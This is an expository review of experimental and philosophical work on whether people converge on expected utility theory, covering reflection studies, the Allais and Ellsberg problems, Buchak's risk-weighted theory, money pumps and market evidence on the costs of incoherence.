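People can't tell from an abstract rule why they might want to break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants violated rules they had selected at least as often as rules they had not (30% of the time, compared with 24%). Many may have agreed to independence before seeing a case where it required a choice they disliked. The Osnabrück participants considered the principle alongside specific gambles, and many decided against it.

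The absurd rules may have made the sensible ones look better. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 82% of participants selected branch independence, compared with 40% in Herweg and colleagues' experiment in Bonn. But the Bonn experiment also used different wording, pictures and gambles, so the absurd rules may explain only part of the difference.

In a separate test of the display's effect, another 112 participants saw the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and probabilities. None violated dominance, compared with 52% of those whose display emphasized what they might miss. The display had little effect on whether people stood by their violations of the other three axioms, as 71–87% of the clear violations were still intentional with the plain lists.

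Pressure to please the experimenter is harder to rule out. Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs, so being asked to reconsider was evidently not enough to make them change their answers. But the computer pointed out a conflict only when there was one, and students may have taken that as a hint. In Osnabrück, 53% of people switched after reading Savage's argument and 36% after reading Allais's. If they were simply obeying, the rates should have been similar. This evidence isn't decisive either, because the two arguments went to different people, and those who had violated the principle may have been less sure of their choices to begin with.

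Failure to understand probably explains many of the violations that people left alone. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 90% of participants selected dominance, more than any other rule, yet people corrected only 29% of their violations of it. Few of them could have wanted worse odds for the same prizes, so they probably didn't see how the rule applied, even with an explanation on the screen. Bayle and colleagues point out that people tend to correct violations of simple rules but leave violations of rules that involve mixtures of gambles. Difficulty understanding would also explain why Benjamin and colleagues found so much correction after breaking independence into easy steps. But if people keep violating independence because it confuses them, their violations can't show that they reject it, as Bayle and colleagues also suggest.

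### Which axioms does reflection support?

Transitivity has the strongest support. In the Cornell study, circular preferences nearly disappeared. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants corrected most of theirs and never changed their choices to fit the opposite rule. Herweg and colleagues found that only about 13% of their participants stood by circular choices, with gambles chosen to tempt people to decide by regret. The evidence for irrelevant alternatives is similar, although the effect in the replication was modest.

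On reflection, people also endorse dominance, more than any other rule, even though they are poor at correcting their violations of it. Participants in Bonn always followed it when the display made the better gamble obvious. A more capable agent, or a person who saw the options more clearly, would presumably violate it less.

People disagree about the independence axiom. Many accept it in the abstract and in small steps, and some follow Savage in changing their choices to comply once they see how it applies. But arguments against it also persuade people, and in Osnabrück the arguments for and against it together left the overall rate of violation unchanged. A minority keep the Allais pattern after reading the case against that pattern. This is less convergence than one would expect from Omohundro's or Yudkowsky's argument once people have had their incoherence pointed out, though none of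 these participants stood to lose more than a few euros or dollars.

None of the recent experiments properly tested completeness, because they generally made people choose one of the options. The closest evidence comes from the Cornell students who declined to rank options about which they had circular preferences. When Benjamin and colleagues asked why, 45.6% of the answers were that they didn't know which option they preferred, and only 15.0% were that the options were equally good. Some of these students may just have been tired, but others may have had real gaps in their preferences that reflection had not filled.

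## Can a fully reflective person reasonably reject expected utility?

A fully reflective person can probably reject expected utility reasonably, but some departures are easier to defend than others. People with gaps in their preferences can escape the money pumps aimed at those gaps without choosing something they like less. People who give extra weight to risk, or who avoid unknown probabilities, can also escape money pumps, but only by letting gambles that are already over influence their current choices. Philosophers disagree about whether that is reasonable.

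### Allais's case for caution

Most participants at the 1952 Paris conference agreed that expected utility theory describes real people badly. According to Mongin, Allais thought the only remaining question was whether a rational person should follow the theory. Appealing to the axioms couldn't answer it, since one can also ask why a rational person should follow them. Allais defined a rational person as someone who ranks the options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and respects dominance. Someone can meet all three conditions and still show the Allais pattern.

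Allais also gave reasons for choosing that way. Option 1A guarantees a fortune, and a very prudent person may value the guarantee itself. In the second choice neither option guarantees anything, so the same person can try for the larger prize. More generally, the value of one chance in a gamble can depend on the other chances it is combined with. Tickets 1 to 11 pay $1 million in both 1A and 2A, but in 1A they complete a guarantee, while in 2A they leave an 89% chance of nothing. Independence requires a person to judge those tickets without regard to the other 89.

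The French economist Morlat put a grislier example to the conference, in which no option is certain:

| | Guillotined | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1 million francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| First choice, riskier option | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| Second choice, safer option | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| Second choice, riskier option | 50% | – | – | 50% |

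Many of the people Morlat asked took the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. This violates independence, because the second choice differs from the first only in replacing a 48% chance of 1,000 francs with a 48% chance of death in both options. But the pattern is easy to understand, since doubling a 1% risk of death seems serious, while someone who already faces a 49% risk may hardly care about one more percentage point.

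Mongin thinks such reasons show only that a rational person may depart from expected utility, not that anyone has to. Valuing certainty is like disliking risk in general, which is neither rational nor irrational in itself. But Mongin also finds a more ambitious argument in Allais, that rational people act on general rules they are prepared to answer for. If someone endorses a rule of favouring certainty, and that rule allows only the Allais choices, it would be irrational for them to follow expected utility theory.

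Savage's argument from the 100 tickets is the main obstacle to this defence. Hagen objected in 1972 that it depends on how the tickets are laid out. If tickets 91 to 100, rather than 2 to 11, win the $5 million in option 2B, the odds are the same, but setting aside the shared tickets no longer makes the two choices identical. This objection is weaker than it looks, because someone who cares only about the odds has to choose the same way under every layout, including Savage's.

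### Buchak's theory of risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak has turned this kind of caution into a general theory. To utilities and probabilities, Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a third ingredient, which is how much a person cares about what happens in the worse cases compared with the better ones. List a gamble's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is then

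REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of xᵢ or better) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)]

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. The person starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which they are sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement on it. The risk function r sets how much an improvement counts, given the chance of getting it. It never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25% of its value.

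Buchak's example is a choice between a stable job with utility 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up offers a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

which is just enough to beat the stable job. With r(p) = p², it scores only

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10

so a cautious person takes the stable job.

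The same risk function produces the Allais pattern. Let u(0) = 0, u(1M) = 1 and u(5M) = 2.

| Option | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 1B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| 2A: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| 2B: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

Giving up one percentage point of probability matters much more to this person in the first choice than in the second. Going from a 100% to a 99% chance of at least $1 million lowers the weight on that million by 0.0199. Going from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.0021.

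Buchak argues that people who choose like this are reasoning well about how to get what they want. Even when people know how much they value each outcome and how likely it is, they all still have to decide how much worse a worst case to accept in exchange for a better average. Expected utility theory allows only one answer. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) extends Buchak's theory to people who care above all about the worst possible outcome, or about the best.

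In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) object that nobody is ever offered a sure outcome. Someone who wins $1 million may still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or have an unusually happy life. Expected utility theory gives the same answer whether or not a person spells out these possibilities. Buchak's theory doesn't, so she holds that her theory applies only to fully described outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives. With a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where $1 million adds 1, option 1B scores 0.900 and 1A scores 0.887. Option 2B still scores higher than 2A, so the Allais pattern disappears. They also consider r(p) = p² extreme, because someone with that risk function who valued every dollar equally would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

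Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that $1 million mainly protects people against the worst outcomes, so the curves should be lopsided, and suitably lopsided curves restore the Allais pattern. She adds that people considering the Allais problem are supposed to treat the prizes as final, and that their reasoning is sound for such prizes even if real money is different. This second reply defends the theory better than it defends the choice of a real $1 million. A person who thought hard about everything that could still go wrong might choose as an expected utility maximizer would, without accepting independence.

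The philosopher James Joyce suggests that people may show the pattern because they start to think of the sure million as already theirs, and then give too much weight to losing it. Buchak agrees that this would be irrational, but cites a study by Oliver (2003) in which people chose between health outcomes instead of money. Of the 38 participants, 14 showed the Allais pattern, and seven of those explained both of their choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three mixed the two. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show whether someone's attitude to risk is defensible.

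### Unknown probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, described a different problem. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are each black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a person chooses between bets A and B, then between C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
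| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. If they were maximizing expected utility, preferring A would mean they thought red more likely than black. Preferring D would mean they thought "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow", and so black more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both preferences. These preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays, and yellow pays the same for both bets in each pair.

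A and D are attractive because their odds are known. A wins with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3, while the chance of winning could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 for B and from 1/3 to 1 for C. Ellsberg (1961) argues in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people don't want to conform to Savage's axioms in such cases, and that their behaviour is "deliberate and orderly". They act as if the worst case were somewhat more likely than in their best estimate, though they don't expect it to happen.

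A simple rule of this kind gives equal weight to the best estimate of a bet's chances and to the lowest possible figure. If the best estimate is that half of the 60 balls are black, B scores 1/6 (halfway between 1/3 and 0) and C scores 1/2 (halfway between 2/3 and 1/3). A and D keep their scores of 1/3 and 2/3, so the rule favours A over B and D over C. A critic can reply that someone with no reason to expect more black balls than yellow should treat black as having a probability of 1/3. But that figure comes from ignorance, and it isn't obviously a mistake to trust it less than the figure for red, which comes from counting balls.

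### Gaps in preferences

Unlike caution and distrust of unknown odds, gaps in preferences can arise even when a person knows exactly what each option involves. Suppose a graduate can become a lawyer on $100,000 a year or a clarinettist in an orchestra, and after long thought prefers neither. If an extra $1,000 from the law firm doesn't settle the matter, she has a gap in her preferences, like the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both used versions of it. Raz concludes that such options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang holds that they can still be compared and are "on a par".

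The graduate might instead have a definite preference that she hasn't found yet, as Diaconis came to think about his own choice between universities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that completeness doesn't require anyone to have ranked every pair of options in advance. A person has complete preferences if they would reach a ranking whenever they compared two options, just as a calculator can work out any sum without storing every answer. This answers the complaint that completeness requires too much of human memory, but it doesn't help with the graduate, who has compared her options and still has no ranking.

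### Money pumps for people who look ahead

The pizza diner in Yudkowsky's money pump loses money by judging each trade on its own. A diner who knows the whole sequence in advance can refuse some of the trades, so Gustafsson designs pumps that also work on people with foresight. Suppose the diner, who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, holds a mushroom slice and knows that three offers are coming:

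1. Pay a cent to keep the mushroom slice and end the trading.
2. Swap mushroom for onion and end the trading.
3. Swap mushroom for pineapple.

The diner would accept the last offer, so refusing the onion would leave them with pineapple. They prefer onion to pineapple, so they would accept the onion. Refusing to pay the cent would therefore leave them with onion, and they would rather pay a cent and keep the mushroom. So the diner pays to keep a slice they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

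The Allais pattern needs a different decision tree, with choices before and after a ticket is drawn. Before the draw, the person can pay a fee to guarantee $1 million. Otherwise, tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million, and tickets 1 to 11 let the person choose between $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Suppose the person follows Buchak's theory with the risk function and utilities above, and the fee reduces the utility of the million from 1 to 0.995.

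| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Score before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't pay, then take the million | $1M | $1M | $1M | 1 |
| Pay to lock it in | $1M less the fee | $1M less the fee | $1M less the fee | 0.995 |
| Don't pay, then swap | $0 | $5M | $1M | 0.9901 |

Before the draw, the best plan is to refuse the fee and take the million. But if one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn and the person then considers only what is still available, the swap scores (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 and the million scores 1.

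- A naive chooser picks the best plan without asking whether they will stick to it. They refuse to pay, and then swap if they get the chance. They have followed the plan that they ranked last.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts the swap. For them, refusing to pay leads to a plan worth 0.9901, so they pay the fee and get 0.995. Whichever ticket comes up, they have less than if they had refused the fee and taken the million.
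- A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it. They refuse to pay, take the million and lose nothing.

People with other attitudes to risk might not want to swap after the draw, but Gustafsson has a money pump for everyone with the Allais pattern. A coin toss gives the person option 2A on heads and option 1B on tails. After the toss, a trader offers to exchange 2A for 2B, or 1B for 1A, for a small fee. The person accepts either offer, because they prefer 2B to 2A and 1A to 1B. But before the toss, they have a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the exchanges. A sophisticated chooser foresees that they would pay the fee without improving these odds, so they pay the trader a smaller fee at the start to go away.

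The same method works on people who dislike unknown probabilities. Suppose they get bet C if the coin lands heads and bet B if it lands tails. Before the toss, they have exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever colour comes out of the urn, so they face no uncertainty about their odds. But once the coin lands, they hold a bet with unknown odds and will pay to exchange C for D or B for A. Viewed from before the toss, those exchanges also leave them with exactly a 50% chance.

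### Should past risks count?

The philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolute choice by arguing that people who keep to their plans do better by their own standards than sophisticated choosers. The economist Mark Machina offers a defence that needs no willpower. He argues that the risks a person has already run can still affect their preferences. In the ticket example, a person who still counts tickets 12 to 100 after the draw compares 1 with 0.9901, as before, and does not want to swap. Allais gave Samuelson a similar answer in Paris. Mongin reports him saying that reasoning from after the draw leaves out how the different chances combine, which Allais thought a rational person could care about.

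The opposing principle is that only the options still open should affect a choice. The economist Peter Hammond based an argument for independence on a principle of this kind in the 1980s, and Gustafsson's money pumps also depend on it. Gustafsson argues that the resolute chooser faces a dilemma. If they still prefer the swap after the draw, taking the million means choosing against everything they now care about. If they have come to prefer the million, they have abandoned the preference that made them exploitable, as the money pump was meant to show they should.

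In Machina's best-known example, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. Once the coin has favoured Abigail, the mother wants to give her the treat and not toss again, although the options look the same as they did before the toss. Gustafsson replies that the mother values fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat". In gambling, it is harder to say what a losing ticket adds to a million dollars. That makes Machina's example a poor analogy for gambling, but it doesn't show that past risks must be irrelevant. A money pump can't settle whether they are relevant either, because it works only on people who already ignore them. Buchak likewise holds that no argument from sure loss shows that only expected utility maximizers are rational.

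### A policy for people with gaps

Chang suggested a simple money pump for people with incomplete preferences. The graduate has a $100,000 offer from the law firm and can exchange it for the orchestra job, then exchange that for the same law job at $99,000. Because she has no preference between the orchestra job and the law job at either salary, she might make both exchanges and lose $1,000 a year, though nothing forces her to.

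Thornley's policy prevents the loss by forbidding the agent to take any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The graduate has turned down $100,000 at the law firm, so she will not accept $99,000 there and stays with the orchestra. Thornley shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent enters a series of trades only if at least one possible result is no worse than anything it gives up by entering, so the policy always leaves it an acceptable option.

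Gustafsson has a pump that does force people with gaps to lose, if they look only at the options still open and avoid needless risks. The graduate knows that she can take any of these offers or wait for the next:

1. The law job at $99,000.
2. The law job at $98,000.
3. The orchestra job at full pay.
4. A final choice between the law job at $100,000 and the orchestra job at slightly reduced pay.

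At the last step she might choose either job. If she waited at step 3, she could end up with the reduced orchestra pay and could not get anything she prefers to full pay, so she would take the orchestra job at full pay. At step 2 she would then be choosing between $98,000 and the orchestra, and might take either. That makes waiting at step 1 risky too, so she accepts $99,000, although she could have had $100,000 by waiting.

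With Thornley's policy, she can safely wait. She has already turned down $99,000, so she won't take $98,000. If she also turns down the orchestra job at full pay, she won't take it at reduced pay. She ends up with either the orchestra job at full pay or the law job at $100,000.

In replies to Thornley, Gustafsson calls this policy a form of resolute choice that he had already rejected in his book. He argues that a person making the last choice has no reason to care what they could have had earlier. He adds that a wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, because completing one's preferences would avoid them too. But he concedes in his book that this kind of resolute choice never makes anyone choose against a preference. His objection is that breaking the policy at the last step wouldn't be irrational, so rationality can't require people to keep it. That objection matters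 less for predicting what capable people will do, because they can keep the policy without giving up anything they want, whereas completing their preferences means inventing a ranking they don't have.

Other critics have asked whether following the policy amounts to having complete preferences. Thornley answers that the two lead to different behaviour. Someone who follows the policy might exchange the law job for the orchestra job, exchange it back, and then refuse the orchestra job even with a small pay rise. A person with complete preferences who made the first two exchanges would have to be indifferent between the jobs, and so would have to accept the better-paid orchestra job. One critic designed a case in which an agent would supposedly pay to complete its preferences, but later found that an agent following the policy already avoids the loss.

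Thornley also argues that doubts about completeness undermine Gustafsson's case for the other axioms, but this is only partly right. Gustafsson's arguments for the full-strength versions of transitivity and independence assume completeness, while his money-pump arguments against circular preferences and the Allais pattern do not. A person therefore can't defend either by pointing out that their preferences are incomplete elsewhere.

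### Putting the regret into the outcome

Treating "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome defends the Allais choices without giving up expected utility, but only if the regret is severe. With u(1M) = 1 and u(5M) = 2, let the regretful version of nothing have a utility of −d. Preferring 1A to 1B then requires

1 > 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 − 0.01 × d

so d must be greater than 9. The regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as winning $1 million is good.

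If the regret comes from knowing that the other option would have paid $1 million, ticket 1 causes the same regret in 2B as in 1B. Option 2B then scores 0.20 − 0.01 × d, which is below option 2A's 0.11 whenever d is greater than 9. Regret of this kind therefore can't produce the Allais pattern when people see the tickets lined up. Some of the Osnabrück participants kept the pattern with the tickets in front of them, so the explanation has to be something more specific, such as the pain of having thrown away a guarantee.

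Some redescriptions are clearly legitimate. Gustafsson discusses a person who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, visit Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home. The circle disappears if staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering, because staying at home then counts as two different options. But the pizza diner could defend their choices in the same way, by saying that mushroom when onion was available is a different meal from mushroom when pineapple was available. If any redescription were allowed, every pattern of choice would count as coherent, and people could not converge toward coherence.

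Gustafsson's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. He admits that this makes his theory no longer purely formal, because someone now has to judge which concerns are rational. Allais's defenders and critics disagree about that. Buchak avoids the problem by refusing to redescribe her theory as expected utility with more complicated outcomes.

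### What each departure gives up

| Departure | How a person with foresight can avoid a sure loss | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences | Refuse trades they prefer, or change the preferences | Acting on their own preferences, or the preferences themselves |
| Extra weight on risk, or aversion to unknown probabilities | Keep to a plan, or let past risks affect present preferences | The principle that only the options still open matter |
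| Gaps in preferences | Never take something worse than an option they turned down | The same principle, but only where they have no preference |
| Regret or risk counted as part of the outcome | Satisfy the axioms under the new description | Some or all of the axioms' power to rule out choices |

The threat of loss gives people a reason to avoid being exploited, but adopting the axioms is only one way to do that. Someone with circular preferences can say little to defend them, which fits the finding that most people revise such preferences when they notice them. The graduate has the strongest case for keeping her preferences as they are. The cautious gambler's case falls between these two, because the plan that protects them may require them to refuse a gamble they have come to want. Omohundro's self-modifying agent would have the same options, and could make itself better at keeping plans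 instead of making itself maximize expected utility.

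## Does incoherence cost people enough to push them out of it?

Some inconsistent choices cost people money, but researchers have seldom measured how much, and people often don't notice the loss. In laboratory experiments, when a trader repeatedly exploits one inconsistency, people usually correct it within a few rounds, but the correction carries over only partly to their other inconsistencies.

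### The search for human money pumps

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), searched the research literature for evidence that inconsistency makes people poorer, less healthy or less accurate.

| Kind of inconsistency | What they searched | Evidence of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences | 107 articles | Nobody whom a trader had continually exploited |
| Preference reversals | 1,036 articles | Only 4 tested for a cost |
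| Framing effects | Hundreds of studies | Some negotiation exercises, which could affect students' grades |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 200 publications | None |

They also asked about 1,000 decision researchers for examples and received ten suggestions, only one of which deserved a closer look. In that study, people's hypothetical bets implied that two events were more likely to both happen than one of them was to happen at all. An older experiment had found much the same with real payoffs.

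Arkes and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or found none and failed to publish. The searches also missed less direct evidence, such as the link between consistency and household wealth in the Dutch panel. In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, Gigerenzer (2019) suggests that the supposed fallacies have little measurable economic or psychological effect. This claim is too strong, because most of the researchers never tried to measure such effects. Violating dominance also has a cost by definition, since the person accepts worse odds of the same prizes.

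Arkes and colleagues found one study in which people who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average, even after adjustment for attitudes to risk. The study included more than 800 people, who answered 72 problems. Their higher average earnings don't show that the inconsistent people got more of what they wanted, since a coherent person may accept lower average earnings for more safety.

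### When sensible rules look incoherent

Arkes and colleagues also argue that useful rules of behaviour can produce inconsistent choices. They describe a model of an animal that uses one unit of energy per period and starves if its reserves run out. It can feed in places where it has some chance of finding two units of food:

| Place | Chance of food | Risk of death from a predator | Average change in energy |
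|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.1 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 | +0.5 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units out of 40, the animal survives best by choosing B over A, C over B and A over C, probably because it will face the same pair of places again. If the alternative to A is C, the animal can stay safely at A and go to C when it runs low. If the alternative is B, it would recover slowly, so it has to build up reserves early.

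Similarly, a polite guest may leave the last apple in a bowl but take an apple when there are two. This violates the rule about irrelevant alternatives, unless "the last apple" counts as a different option. In both cases, describing the options more fully removes the inconsistency. Sensible behaviour can therefore look incoherent under a simple description, but neither example shows that the animal or the guest loses anything by it.

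Finding inconsistencies can also take a lot of time. Someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances would have nearly 4.5 million pairs of beliefs to compare. At one second per pair, that would take about 156 eight-hour days (Arkes and colleagues say over six years, apparently a miscalculation). Contradictions among three or more beliefs would take far longer to find. Omohundro expected agents to remove their weaknesses only where doing so would not take too many resources, and for people it often would.

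### Economists and a cancer test

Expected utility depends on probabilities, so inconsistent beliefs could lead to bad decisions. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, looked for signs of this among 133 men at an annual meeting of the American Economic Association, 123 of them economists. They asked the men about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer.

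An interviewer told the men that, among men in their 50s without symptoms, 5% test positive and 2.5% have the cancer. The men then estimated the chance that someone who tests positive has cancer, and the chance that someone with cancer tests positive. Out of 1,000 such men, 50 would test positive and 25 would have cancer. If 17 were in both groups, the first chance would be 17/50 (34%) and the second 17/25 (68%). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence, makes the first chance half the second whatever the number in both groups, so someone who knew nothing else about the test could still give consistent answers.

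Only 24 men gave answers in exactly that ratio. Another 36 put the chance of cancer after a positive test above 50%, which is impossible when 50 men test positive and only 25 have cancer.

Berg and colleagues measured accuracy with separate questions about an American man's lifetime chances of being diagnosed with prostate cancer (17.7%) and of dying from it (2.8%). The 24 consistent men missed these figures by a factor of about 3.5 on average, and the others by about 2.5. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that consistency improved accuracy. Among the 125 men with complete answers, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.04. Inconsistency also didn't predict whether a man had taken the test himself, but a doctor's influence did, raising the probability by about 27 percentage points after adjustment for other factors.

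The study measured consistency with a single pair of answers, and accuracy with questions about published statistics, which nobody could answer just by being consistent. It had about a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of one third between the two, but could easily have missed a weaker one. It also didn't measure harm, since having the test isn't necessarily a mistake. It is therefore good evidence that consistent people can be badly misinformed, but weak evidence that inconsistency does no harm.

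### Trading coherence for accuracy

Some methods of judgment may be more accurate because they allow contradictions. Thorstad, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, argues that people with limited time and attention often face this trade-off. The full paper, *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, gives the example of judging which of two cities is larger from a list of clues, with the most reliable first. A very simple rule is to stop at the first clue on which the cities differ. Someone who follows it will never make circular judgments, but may rely on one misleading clue. A more careful rule is to continue until one city is ahead by two clues. Suppose three cities have these scores:

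| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Someone comparing A with B has to use all five clues, and judges A larger. They need four clues to compare B with C, and judge B larger. But the first two clues both favour C over A, so they stop there and judge C larger than A, which makes the three judgments circular.

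Thorstad argues that the careful rule is more accurate but doesn't measure by how much. A simple calculation supports the claim. Suppose each clue independently points to the larger city 70% of the time, and there are as many clues as the person needs. The simple rule is then right 70% of the time. Under the careful rule, two successive clues are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they cancel out and the person continues. The final answer is right with probability

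0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84

after about 3.4 clues on average. Real clues tend to overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller.

Someone with more time could add up every city's scores, giving A 6, B 5 and C 2, and never form circular preferences. So the trade-off depends on limited effort, and a more capable agent might escape it in this example. Thorstad expects greater sophistication to bring new contradictions, because sophisticated creatures use more information and more methods. He points out that researchers have documented much more incoherence in humans than in other animals. But researchers can also ask humans many more kinds of question.

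Experiments offer some support for the idea that incoherence can be useful. *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016) found that a process that produces circular choices can improve accuracy when random noise in the brain affects decisions. In this process, a person compares two options feature by feature and gives less weight to whichever is worse on each feature. This exaggerates the difference between the options, so noise is less likely to reverse the decision. In a later study, *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, people whose choices were noisier relied on this process more, with a correlation above 0.43.

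These results seem to conflict with a theorem that Thorstad discusses, under which a person can always make incoherent probabilities more accurate by moving them towards the nearest coherent ones. Suppose someone gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance as well. If inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors, they score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Changing both figures to 50% lowers the score to 0.50. Thorstad replies that the theorem compares finished sets of beliefs, while his trade-off concerns the methods that produce them. Someone who notices a contradiction may therefore have good reason to fix it without having any reason to give up the method that led to it.

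### Do markets exploit inconsistent customers?

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, estimated how much money a trader could extract from ordinary shoppers. Their method also applies to the earlier example of two inconsistent budgets. The participant spent 80 on one combination when the other would have cost 70, and spent 100 on the other when the first would have cost 90. A trader who bought each combination at the prices where the participant had rejected it, and sold it to them at the prices where they had chosen it, would make 10 + 10 = 20, or 11% of the 180 the participant spent.

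Echenique and colleagues applied this to two years of food purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 made contradictory choices at least once, but a trader could typically have extracted only about 6% of their food spending, or $12.80 a month. Echenique and colleagues could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained even this. Because the trader is hypothetical, the figure measures the households' exposure rather than their actual losses.

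A real trader needs a way to reach such people. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) gives a theoretical model of how this could happen. Its buyers ask one person who has already bought a lottery ticket how it went, and buy if the answer is good. If a ticket has an even chance of winning $10 or losing $20, half of these buyers will ask a winner and accept a bet that loses $5 on average. Speculative trade in a worthless asset can exploit people in the same way, although the paper's 2006 version adds that the market limits how much they lose. The buyers' main mistake is to learn from too little evidence, which someone with perfectly coherent preferences could also do.

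Competition may also protect inconsistent people. If one trader charged the pizza diner a cent per swap, a rival could offer the same swap for less, until the diner was paying almost nothing. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive market, people whose preferences change over time never make a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, though a monopolist could exploit them. An earlier version by Yariv and Laibson (2004) adds that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. Where competition prevents these losses, it also removes the pressure on people to become coherent.

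People can lose money through incoherent choices without anyone running a money pump. The economists Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied 23,894 employees of an American company who chose among health insurance plans. Many plans were dominated, so choosing one was like paying an extra $600 in premiums to avoid a possible bill of $500. Most employees chose a dominated plan, at a cost equal to about 24% of their premiums, and most did not switch to a better one the following year. The study is much stronger evidence of a cost than the grocery figures, because no attitude to risk could justify these choices. It is also evidence that people can keep losing money this way without noticing.

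### Local repair or general convergence?

A defender of the convergence claim can reply that money pumps are rare because people become coherent once they notice them. The four studies of preference reversals that tested for costs largely support this. Someone shows a preference reversal if, for example, they would rather play a safe bet than a risky one but value the safe bet at $3 and the risky one at $5. A trader can sell them the risky bet for $5, exchange it for the safe one and buy that back for $3, making $2.

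In one of the experiments, 33% of choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of such trading and fell below 5% after nine. In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In a third, by Cherry and Shogren, only 2 of 54 people still reversed their preferences after three rounds. In the fourth, the number of reversals was already low and did not fall, but each one cost 39% less on average.

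People can stop these losses by changing the price they put on one bet, without making their other preferences more consistent. In a further experiment that Arkes and colleagues describe, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the risky bet but price the safe one higher. The researchers attributed this to a feature of their procedure, but the result shows that people can correct one inconsistency and acquire another.

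The 54 people in Cherry and Shogren's study also seem to be the same people whose answers to the Allais problem became more consistent after real arbitrage. If so, part of the lesson carried over to a different kind of problem. But the change fell well short of general convergence, because more than half of them still violated expected utility theory on the Allais problem when almost all had stopped reversing their preferences between bets.

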